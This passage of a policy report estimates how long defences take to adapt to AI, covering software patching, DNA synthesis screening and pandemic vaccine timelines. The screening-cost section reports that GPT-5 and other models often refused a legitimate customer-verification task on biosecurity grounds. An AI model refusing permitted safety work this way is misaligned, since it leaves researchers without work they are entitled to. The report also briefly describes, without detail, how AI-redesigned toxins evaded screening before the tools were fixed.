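The security company Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, gives a median of only nine days. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon waits until the whole organisation has finished. If a hospital updates half of its computers within nine days and the last one on day 43, Qualys's method gives nine days and Verizon's gives 43, though an attacker may need only that last computer to get in.

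*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of the cases Qualys tracked were still unpatched four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no near-term prospect of a fix. Organisations closed more cases than in any earlier year, but the total number of cases had grown by 78% in twelve months.

Verizon suggested that this might be a "speed of light" for any process in which people have to assess, schedule and approve every change. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap. The steady median partly supports him, but some organisations do better with the same public information by working out which flaws attackers are likely to use and patching those before CISA lists them. They dealt with 63.7 million cases this way in 2025, 30% more than the year before, but total cases grew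 faster, so the share caught early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. Google's security division, Mandiant, measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch was released.

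An average like this can mislead. If attackers used one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 10 days after theirs, the mean would be −7.5 days, though three of the four patches came out in time. The full spread of times is more useful. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day the flaw became public, down from 29% in 2025, and used another 15% within the following month. An organisation that installed every patch within a month of the flaw becoming public would therefore have been ahead of the first known attack in about 61% of cases, if a patch was available from the start of that month.

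However, the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Garrity told the magazine that frontier models seemed more likely to help companies strengthen their software than to help attackers find flaws first. The fall in attacks before publication fits that view. The faster attacks after publication point to a different danger, since anyone can locate a flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch. If AI makes that comparison easy, each patch exposes the people who have not yet installed it.

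So far there is little sign that attackers are exploiting the Glasswing flaws. Of the 126 that had public records by mid-2026, VulnCheck could confirm attacks on one. But exploiting software flaws has become the most common way into a network, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's reports. That change came before the most capable AI models.

### Log4j

Some flaws persist for many years after a patch is released. Log4j is a small open-source library that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. According to IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), researchers discovered a flaw in it in 2021 that let China, Iran and ransomware gangs break into critical systems around the world. The handful of volunteers who maintained the library released a first fix little more than two weeks after a researcher privately reported the flaw, which is about average for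 Glasswing's serious flaws.

Removing the old code was slow even with a patch available, because software makers had built Log4j into their products, often inside another component, and many organisations did not know they had it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or roughly 16 people working for a year, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that examined the episode in 2022. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

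Old flaws like this can stay dangerous for years. Of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's half-year sample, 11% had been public for more than four years before anyone saw an attack on them. Attackers can therefore exploit the 9% of cases that organisations leave open at a later date, perhaps with a better AI model.

### Equipment that cannot stop

The slowest systems to update are often industrial control systems, which open valves, switch circuits and run production lines. Besides waiting for a planned shutdown to install a patch, an operator may need the manufacturer to confirm that the machine will still work safely with it. NIST's guide to securing these systems puts their typical life at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers, so a controller can easily remain in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it.

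The best figure for equipment of this general kind comes from hospitals. According to IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), 53% of hospital equipment contains critical vulnerabilities, and hospitals take 491 days on average, or about 16 months, to apply critical security updates to it. An eight-month buffer would end about halfway through that time. Updating power and water equipment could well take longer, but a hospital scanner and a substation differ too much to use the hospital figure as an estimate for power and water.

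In the meantime, operators can protect this equipment by disconnecting it from the internet, restricting who can access it and watching for unusual commands. These changes may take weeks or months instead of years, but they leave the flaw in place, and anyone who gets past the outer defences can still exploit it.

A delay of 491 days also recurs with each new flaw. By the time a hospital finishes installing today's update, it is behind on later ones, so its equipment is always about 16 months out of date. Slowing AI by eight months would let the hospital fix one set of flaws before attackers everywhere could exploit them, but it would not help with the next set unless the hospital also learned to update faster or bought software with fewer flaws.

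### Repairing the software underneath

IFP has proposed two programmes to address the cause of the backlog. Operation Patchlight would spend $2.4 billion over three years. About $1.4 billion would go to finding and fixing flaws in open-source code, including paying people to check the patches and work with maintainers. The other $1 billion would pay companies and non-profits to build AI tools for people who run critical infrastructure, often alone or in very small teams. If a patch clashed with local software at a hospital or power plant, an AI assistant would suggest changes to the system administrator. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap use of their models for five years.

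In The Great Refactor, IFP makes a narrower proposal, for an independent organisation with about $100 million and a staff of tens to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. Much old software is in C or C++, languages that allow a program to read or write memory it should not touch. Such errors account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and contributed to the WannaCry attack of 2017, among others. They were also the flaw in about two thirds of the vulnerability records that Anthropic had made public by November. Programs in Rust, a newer language, largely avoid these errors because the compiler checks how a program uses memory and rejects unsafe code before it can run.

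The organisation would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers, have AI produce the translation, and test whether the new version behaves exactly like the old one. Specialists would then review it. Finally, the people who depend on the library would have to be persuaded to switch. IFP expects this to take three to five years, and says that human review now takes longer than the translation. Similarly, Google took six years to cut the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors from 76% to 24%.

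AI may shorten the translation further. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the developers of Bun, a programming tool with 22 million monthly downloads, used AI to help rewrite it quickly in Rust. But they were rewriting their own project, which avoids the hardest part of IFP's plan. Bun was also not written in C, and Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* notes that no universal tool yet translates C into safe Rust in a fully predictable way.

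Rust would not have prevented every flaw. Anthropic classifies the wolfSSL flaw as a failure to check certificates properly, and programmers can make that mistake in any language. IFP accepts that attackers would move to other weaknesses, and that translated code protects nobody until organisations install it.

Both plans date from August 2025. A year later, IFP was still recommending them as proposals and described Patchlight as a more ambitious version of Glasswing and Daybreak. If the Great Refactor began in January 2027 and took three to five years, it would finish between January 2030 and January 2032, so even a three-year programme would just miss IFP's deadline.

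### Replacing the world's encryption

Governments already plan to replace the public-key encryption that protects most online communication, a change that affects nearly every computer. A powerful enough quantum computer could break this encryption. Nobody has built one, so defenders have had an unusually long warning, and they began early. NIST invited designs for resistant methods in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. A 2022 US presidential memorandum set a target of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. In 2025 the NCSC asked British organisations to identify by 2028 which systems they need to change, to move the most important ones by 2031, and to finish by 2035.

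The first call for designs came 19 years before the final deadline. Eight of those years went into choosing and testing the mathematics, a step most software defences do not need. The remaining eleven are a better guide to how long governments think it takes to replace one component everywhere, including in equipment that cannot be updated, though they are still a target rather than a measurement. Organisations might move faster if a quantum computer seemed close, and some will surely miss the 2035 deadline.

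### From days to decades

A slowdown of a few months would help most with work that takes slightly longer than the time available, such as a round of updates to hospital equipment. Owners of ordinary computers can patch them within the present buffer if they act promptly, and the oldest industrial equipment would still be in use after any slowdown that Amodei has proposed. In the table, the time for changing settings is a rough judgement, and the other times come from the measurements, proposals and deadlines above.

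| Work | Time | What would narrow the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing default settings and adding a second proof of identity at login | days to weeks | timings from small hospitals and water companies |
| Writing a fix for a serious flaw | two weeks on average | figures that include flaws still waiting for a fix |
| Installing a patch throughout an organisation | median 43 days | Verizon's next study, if it covers the months after Mythos Preview appeared |
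| Updating hospital equipment | 491 days on average | separate figures for each type of device, and the same for industrial equipment |
| Operation Patchlight | three years from funding | results from a smaller programme in one sector |
| Clearing the open-source flaws in Anthropic's queue | nearly four years at the present pace | a trial that pays the maintainers of some projects and compares them with others |
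| Translating 100 million lines into Rust | three to five years from the start | a pilot that times the human review and the switch to the new library |
| Removing vulnerable copies of Log4j | a decade or longer | repeated scans of the same organisations |
| Replacing industrial control equipment | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer | operators' inventories, with the age of each device |
| Moving to quantum-resistant encryption | 19 years, with a target of 2035 | whether organisations meet the 2028 and 2031 milestones |

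## How long it takes to extend DNA synthesis screening

DNA synthesis screening is the biological defence most like a software patch, because a supplier can improve the program that checks its orders without building a factory. Getting every supplier to use such a program takes much longer. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), suppliers began screening in the late 2000s, and by 2024 large suppliers commonly screened orders while smaller ones did so inconsistently. No US federal law yet requires suppliers to screen orders. Machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory are even harder to cover because many are already in use.

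### What a supplier checks

A laboratory that needs a stretch of DNA sends the sequence as text to a company that builds the molecule. Companies that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Software compares the sequence with databases of genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flags any match as a "sequence of concern". *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent national and industry standards agree on the main parts of customer screening. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it.

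Most flagged orders are harmless, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need sequences from dangerous pathogens. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppliers review these orders. A reviewer confirms that the customer works where they claim to, checks sanctions lists and looks for published work that fits the order. The supplier may also ask for documents, such as a grant award or a biosafety approval, before shipping or refusing the order.

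### What screening costs

Reviewers' time is the main cost of screening. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that software flags about 5% of orders and that reviewing one flag can take several hours. Respondents quoted in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* said that following the 2010 US guidance cost about $15 per order, mainly because a specialist with a doctorate had to interpret the matches. That cost stayed flat while DNA became cheaper, so screening took up a growing share of the price.

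Acelas and colleagues cite lower figures for gene-length orders. On average, checking the sequence costs £0.10 per order and checking the customer costs £0.95, but the customer check costs £73 when the software flags an order. If these figures are comparable, suppliers do the full customer check on at most 1.3% of orders (0.95 ÷ 73). Databases that raised fewer false alarms would therefore save more money than faster software.

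AI can also make the customer check cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models and two human experts the same 41 customer profiles, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly decided whether to raise a concern in 90.2% of cases, compared with 89.0% for the experts. Using it cost $1.18 per customer, including a human's final decision on the order, while the experts working alone cost $14.04. With so few profiles, the test could have missed a real difference of several percentage points. One of the researchers' employers also sells screening software. The researchers left out several leading models, including GPT-5, because those models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

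Even a modest screening cost puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors do not screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the checks. This helps to explain why large American suppliers want a law that binds everyone. In June 2026, some of their leaders and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

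### The calendar of the rules

US guidance on DNA synthesis screening was voluntary from 2010 until President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led to a firmer rule. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which made federal money for life-science research conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned dates for the OSTP framework's two stages as 26 April 2025 and 13 October 2026.

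On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was 15 months late. Meanwhile, the second stage of the old framework was approaching. It would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that 11 days before this stage was due to start, the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

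The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a screening tool verified by NIST, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers and institutions that violate the policy can lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated quarter of US research on human pathogens.

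The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write rules for all suppliers. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August and still in committee.

Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Mehta and Hopkins classify the guidance as voluntary. They describe the EU's proposed Biotech Act as much stronger, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. EMJ's *Council Advances European Biotech Act Reforms* reported that EU governments agreed their position on the proposal in June 2026, but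 that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own.

| Rule | Proposed or ordered | Adopted | In force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | October 2023 | April 2024 | planned for April 2025 and October 2026 | superseded in November 2026 |
| US national policy under Executive Order 14292 | May 2025 | November 2026 | in stages until October 2027 | early in its phase-in |
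| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | January 2026 | no | no | bill before Congress |
| UK guidance | not applicable | October 2024 | voluntary since publication | still voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | December 2025 | expected in 2027 | after adoption | still a proposal |

### How long a mandatory regime takes

If the new US policy keeps to its schedule, it will take full effect 29 months after the executive order. The White House spent 18 of those months producing the policy, and the phase-in takes the other 11. Counting from Biden's order of October 2023, the federal government will have taken four years to put a lasting condition on its own research funding.

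The schedule may slip again. Drew Endy of Stanford University says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

A law for the whole market will take longer. NTI wants Congress to pass one early in the session that begins in January 2027, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year. If Congress acted in March 2027, the department took the full year, and suppliers then had the same 11 months to comply, the law would be fully in force in February 2029. That would be about three years after Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their bill, and more than five and a half years after senators introduced the first bills on the subject in July 2023. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the bill passes at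 the first opportunity. The EU also needs one to two years from proposal to expected adoption, before any transition period.

These times are long compared with the warning governments had. Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 came in the same month as Trump's order. If open-weight models reached that level of danger by the end of 2025, the warning time and adaptation buffer together lasted at most about seven months. The shortfall for the US funding rule is then at least 29 − 7 = 22 months.

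Very little of that delay had technical causes. If the White House had met its 90-day deadline, the same phase-in would have ended in July 2026. Missing the deadline added 15 months, three times the longest delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's proposed 60 to 90-day waiting period. Officials could have gained more time for this defence by meeting the deadline than by slowing AI as Amodei suggests.

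### Repairing the screening tools

Updating screening software is quicker than writing the rules, and one repair is well documented. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to redesign a known toxin so that its genetic code looked different. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, reported that virtually all of the redesigned sequences passed screening when the researchers submitted them to four DNA synthesis companies. An official from the US National Security Council advised them against distributing their paper. Publicity before the repair would have helped attackers, as it would with a software flaw.

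A larger group, including people from companies that supply DNA and screening software, then tested the weakness systematically. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The existing tools had missed thousands of redesigned sequences. After developers updated them, the tools caught about 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

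The improvement from almost nothing to 97% is based on two different tests, so the figures are not directly comparable. The near-total failure was in the first trial, which used one toxin, whereas the 97% applies to the sequences judged most dangerous in a much larger test. All of the redesigned proteins were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would have worked as toxins.

The repair took less than 23 months, but its exact length is not known. Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, dates the first technical report to 27 October 2023, just over 23 months before the *Science* paper. That period includes writing and peer review, and *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* had already described the repair and its results before the *Science* paper came out. Even the full period is six months shorter than the US funding rule needs, though far longer than the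 two weeks that open-source maintainers take on average to fix a serious flaw.

Later repairs could go faster now that the companies have worked together once. More will be needed, because better design tools may produce sequences that the updated software does not recognise. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules based on fixed lists of sequences could soon be obsolete. The new US policy has NIST maintain both the list and the algorithm that defines a sequence of concern, so officials can update them without a new law.

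### Machines on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence unless the machine sends it to one. The 2024 framework already covered the sale of these machines and asked manufacturers to build in screening. The new policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The EU proposal also includes duties for benchtop equipment, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

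The American requirement applies only to new machines. In 王's article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines remain in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back.

The time needed to cover existing machines therefore depends on how quickly laboratories replace them. Suppose, for illustration, that owners replace a tenth of today's machines each year from October 2027. Half of the old machines would still be in use in October 2032, and the last would be replaced in 2037. A buy-back programme that removed all the old machines within two years would bring the end date forward to October 2029. An inventory of machines by age, showing which could accept the check as a software update, would narrow the estimate considerably.

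### Which attackers screening stops

Gronvall also objects more broadly that screening leaves other routes open, because scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Suppliers in countries without screening rules leave another gap. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* adds that a screening system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the weak point.

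Supporters reply that screening is one of several defences and should be judged by how much harm it prevents. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finds parts of the new policy vague and its coverage too narrow, but he expects it to make misuse harder. An attacker who cannot buy ready-made DNA needs more laboratory skill, which most novices in the 2025 trial lacked even with an AI model to advise them. Reports of flagged orders can also alert the FBI to someone who later tries another route.

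DNA synthesis screening becomes less effective as AI makes novices more capable. Suppose screening stops 60% of attempts by novices and 10% of attempts by experts. If novices make 90% of the attempts, screening stops 55% of all attempts. If AI then makes half of those novices as capable as experts, that share falls to about a third, even though the screening hasn't changed. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how slowing AI progress could preserve some of the value of existing screening.

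### What audits could settle

Most of what is known about screening comes from suppliers' statements and from tests of their software. Neither shows how often a supplier would fill a dangerous order in practice, when a tired reviewer can approve an order the software flagged. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without validated ways to measure performance, mandatory screening could become a compliance exercise with little security value.

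Under the new US policy, NIST will test both DNA suppliers and their software by simulating attempts at misuse. The most useful result would be the share of undercover test orders that suppliers stop, with separate figures for the sequence check and the customer check. Auditors would also need to record how many legitimate orders suppliers delay or refuse, since a supplier could stop every test order by refusing almost everyone.

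Auditors also need many test orders to measure how reliably a supplier stops them. If a supplier stopped 97 of 100 test orders, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that a supplier stops at least 99%, auditors would need about 300 test orders with no misses. Small suppliers may not receive enough orders for auditors to hide that many among them, so NIST might have to combine results from several companies. It would also have to publish the results without revealing to attackers which companies did badly.

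Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines for making it will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Audits could show whether suppliers reach those targets, but not how many attackers never place an order because of screening. Investigators' records of what became of reported orders would help to estimate that number.

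## How fast vaccines and drugs for a new pandemic can be made

DNA synthesis screening will miss some attackers, so some biological defences have to work after an outbreak has begun. How much vaccines and drugs can help then depends on how quickly scientists respond after sequencing the pathogen's genome, and a quick response takes years of preparation. Slowing AI would give defenders more time to prepare, but it couldn't speed up the response to a virus that was already spreading.

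### The Covid-19 timeline

The Covid-19 vaccines examined by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, were authorised between 326 and 706 days after the virus's sequence became public on 11 January 2020, according to its *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). The previous record was four years, according to GloPID-R's *The need for speed*.

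Developers first use the virus's genetic sequence to choose which part of it to show the immune system. They make a small batch of the vaccine and test it in animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose in a few dozen volunteers, and Phase 2 trials measure the immune response in hundreds. Phase 3 trials give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and count how many in each group fall ill. If the results are good, a regulator authorises the vaccine and health workers start giving it.

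Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna made the first two Covid-19 vaccines that Western regulators authorised. Both used mRNA, a molecule that causes the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins. The durations below are based on dates that the companies and regulators announced at the time. Each ends at authorisation, in Britain for Pfizer-BioNTech and in the United States for Moderna.

| Stage | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
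|---|---|---|
| Sequence to first volunteer (design, first batch, early animal tests) | 103 days | 65 days |
| First volunteer to start of the large efficacy trial | 95 days | 133 days |
| Start of that trial to its first efficacy result | 105 days | 112 days |
| First efficacy result to authorisation | 23 days | 32 days |
| **Sequence to authorisation** | **326 days** | **342 days** |
| Authorisation to first dose outside a trial | 6 days | 3 days |

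Large-scale manufacture has no row of its own because it ran alongside the trials. Companies began making commercial quantities before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and would have had to throw the doses away if the vaccines had failed. CEPI lists other steps that overlapped. Regulators let human trials start before animal tests had finished, because they already had data on other vaccines of the same type. Developers combined trial phases, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

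### What takes time to learn

Some of the remaining time is hard to cut without losing information. A full immune response takes two or three weeks to develop, and both mRNA vaccines needed a second dose three or four weeks after the first. Measuring efficacy takes longer, because researchers must wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people, but its main result was based on 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 of them in the placebo group.

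Safety depends on both time and numbers. The US regulator wanted at least two months of follow-up after the second dose for half of the participants, since nobody can observe a delayed side effect early. The number of participants determines how rare a harm the trial can detect. If n vaccinated people have no case of a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about

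3 / n.

With 22,000 vaccinated volunteers, that rules out any harm more common than about 1 in 7,300.

Other delays produce no useful information, such as the weeks spent negotiating with trial sites or waiting for a committee to meet. CEPI estimates that removing these delays and combining the best methods from every developer could bring a vaccine to authorisation in 250 to 300 days, with a full Phase 3 trial. This assumes that developers have already worked on a related virus and have a suitable type of vaccine available, as they did in 2020.

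### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI set a more ambitious goal, which the G7 and G20 governments endorsed as the 100 Days Mission. The mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture, along with accurate tests and a first drug treatment, within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. CEPI's vaccine plan allows about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype, eight weeks to test it in a rapidly growing group of volunteers and one week for emergency approval.

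Regulators would approve the vaccine before anyone had measured its efficacy, judging it by the immune response it produced and allowing it only for people at the highest risk. Researchers would collect efficacy data during the rollout. Much of the time saved over CEPI's 250-day timeline therefore comes from postponing that evidence. CEPI accepts that this carries new risks and says the goal is worth pursuing only with the right safeguards, especially on safety.

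The plan also depends on five things that must exist before the outbreak:

- **Prototype vaccines** for at least one representative virus in each of the most dangerous families, so that developers can swap in the new virus's proteins.
- **Trial networks** with sites, laboratories and agreed procedures, so that researchers can recruit volunteers at once.
- **Early markers of protection**, such as an antibody level that reliably predicts whether a vaccinated person will resist infection.
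- **"Warm" factories**, which stay in use and can switch to an emergency vaccine within days.
- **Surveillance** that finds and characterises a new pathogen quickly.

A closed factory would need new staff, fresh supplies and an inspection before it could make anything for human use. A warm factory avoids these delays by making ordinary medicines between emergencies. Feldman and Feldman propose keeping such factories stocked with chemicals, cell lines and packaging under standby contracts. In *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, Bennett and Embry (2025) add proposals for regular drills, early human trials of prototype vaccines, and advance approval of the trial plans by regulators. The spare capacity needs funding, and a factory that switches to an emergency vaccine stops making its usual product.

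### Progress so far

Five years after CEPI set the goal, much of this preparation is unfinished. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". The Secretariat, a temporary body that tracks the mission and is due to close in March 2027, follows 13 pathogens that represent the most worrying virus families. In its latest review, ten candidate vaccines had entered their first human trials, but only one, an mpox vaccine for children, had moved into Phase 3. Hantaan virus, which represents a whole virus family, had no approved test, drug or vaccine, and nothing in human trials.

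The other prerequisites are incomplete. Scientists agree on few markers of protection, and no new ones appeared during the year. Manufacturers in poorer countries wait a long time for enzymes, lipids and other supplies. Japan is building factories that can switch from ordinary medicines to emergency vaccines, but expects to have them only by 2028. Governments have also cut funding, including for mRNA vaccines.

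Preparing to make vaccines and drugs quickly in a new pandemic will take years more. During a six-month slowdown in AI, regulators could agree on standard trial plans and governments could stockpile supplies. But six months is much too short to design prototype vaccines for neglected virus families and take them through early trials.

### What the mission would have saved

*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a 100-day vaccine would have helped against Covid-19. The study fitted a model of the epidemic to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. It then started each country's vaccination campaign 232 days earlier, so that the first doses came on 20 April 2020 instead of 8 December, and left the campaigns otherwise unchanged.

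| Scenario | Additional deaths prevented by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Earlier vaccines, with restrictions as they were | 8.33 million |
| Earlier vaccines, with restrictions lifted soon after countries reach vaccination targets | 5.76 million |
| Earlier vaccines, more manufacturing and stronger health systems, with restrictions as they were | 11.01 million |

The first figure is 57% of all excess deaths in that period, so millions of people would still have died. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the lives saved, and high-income countries for 1.33 million. Most rich countries had vaccinated many people before the Delta variant arrived in 2021, while many poorer ones had not. In the second scenario, some of the benefit comes as less time under restrictions, an average of 70 fewer days per country.

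CEPI funded the study, though Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how governments would have behaved if they had expected a vaccine soon, or whether earlier vaccination would have changed how the virus evolved. They make two further assumptions that favour the mission. The first is that the modelled vaccines work as well as the real ones, although regulators would have approved them without knowing that. The second is that factories produce doses on the same schedule but 232 days sooner, which would have required the factories to be ready before the pandemic.

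The COVID-19 vaccination campaign shows how much depends on supply. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the campaign prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, based on officially reported deaths. But more than 90 countries missed the World Health Organization (WHO) target of vaccinating 40% of their people by the end of 2021.

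### Why 100 days is still a long time

An outbreak that nothing holds back grows exponentially. If N₀ people have the virus when scientists recognise it and the number of cases doubles every T days, the number after t days is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

If cases double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, so one case becomes about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If scientists recognise the outbreak only at 1,000 cases, the same growth rate would give about a billion cases 100 days later, although growth would slow before then as the virus ran out of people to infect.

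The doubling time of cases matters far more than small improvements in vaccine development. If it lengthens from five days to ten, cases grow about 1,000-fold in 100 days, and at 20 days they grow 32-fold. To keep an outbreak of 1,000 cases below 100,000 during the 100 days until the first vaccine dose, a country would need a doubling time of at least 15 days. It would have to achieve that through tests, isolation, distancing, masks and cleaner air.

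In 2020 such measures slowed the pandemic greatly. About 200,000 people had died by day 100, and 1.6 million by the time the first vaccine was available, according to Melanie Saville of CEPI, quoted in Healio (2022). Deaths doubled three times in those 226 days, or about once every 75 days. At the five-day rate, they would have doubled 45 times. Saville stressed that the result depends on when officials declare an outbreak and on how long it takes to vaccinate enough people.

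The second of these delays is easy to underestimate. A country of 60 million that gives 500,000 first doses a day needs 120 days to reach everyone, and each person then waits about two weeks for protection. At that rate, five million health workers and other essential staff could get a first dose in ten days. Vaccinating them first keeps hospitals and power stations running but may do little to stop the spread among everyone else.

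### Drugs and vaccines made in advance

One way around these limits is to have a drug ready before anyone knows which virus will appear. A broad-spectrum antiviral works against many related viruses, either by attacking a part they share or by strengthening the patient's own defences. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US regulator authorised one such drug, remdesivir, for emergency use on day 111, because its maker had developed it years earlier against other viruses. It authorised Paxlovid, whose main ingredient Pfizer had designed for the new virus, only on day 711. But remdesivir mainly shortened hospital patients' recovery, from about 15 days to 10, while Paxlovid prevented nearly 90% of hospital admissions and deaths among unvaccinated people at high risk. In a large Ebola trial, more patients also died on remdesivir than on either of two antibody treatments.

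The 100 Days Mission called for at least two antivirals for each high-risk virus family to be ready for Phase 2 trials, and Health Policy Watch's *Global Pandemic Preparedness Report Reveals Lack of Investment in Therapeutics and Vaccines* gives 2026 as the target date. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat still describes the supply of candidates as thin. Funding for research on such treatments fell by 63% in the 2023 financial year and another 39% in 2024. Governments hold stocks of ordinary flu drugs in case H5N1 bird flu starts to spread between people, but it is uncertain how well they work against its current strains.

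Some recent results are more encouraging. A single dose of one long-lasting flu drug gave about 76% protection over a season in a trial with 5,000 adults. An interferon nasal spray, which boosts the body's general antiviral defences, reduced Covid-19 infections by 40% in adults with cancer. Other broad-spectrum compounds have so far worked only in cells and mice. As a rough estimate, a compound at that stage needs two to four more years of toxicity tests, production work and Phase 1 trials before it is ready for Phase 2. Full approval usually takes much longer, in line with the seven to eight years Amodei cites. A programme that started in January 2027 could therefore produce its first new Phase 2-ready drugs between 2029 and 2031.

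Vaccines made in advance have the same advantage. Eighteen vaccines against H5N1 bird flu have approval from at least one regulator, but manufacturers grow many of them in hens' eggs, which could run short in a bird flu outbreak. An older vaccine may also match a new strain poorly, though even partial protection could be valuable for health workers while manufacturers produce a better-matched vaccine. A government that vaccinated people before any outbreak would need very strong evidence of safety, because most of them might never be exposed to the virus.

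This approach works best against viruses that resemble known ones. An attacker might choose a virus that the available drugs don't affect, or alter one to resist them, so a stockpile should contain drugs that work in several ways.

### The case for going faster

Optimists think that designing vaccines and drugs with AI, running smaller trials and deliberately infecting volunteers could make the response much faster than in 2020. Feldman and Feldman propose using AI to identify a new virus's weak points and design an antibody against it, with computer simulations and many parallel laboratory tests to weed out the failures. CEPI is building an AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to help choose vaccine candidates and speed up decisions throughout development.

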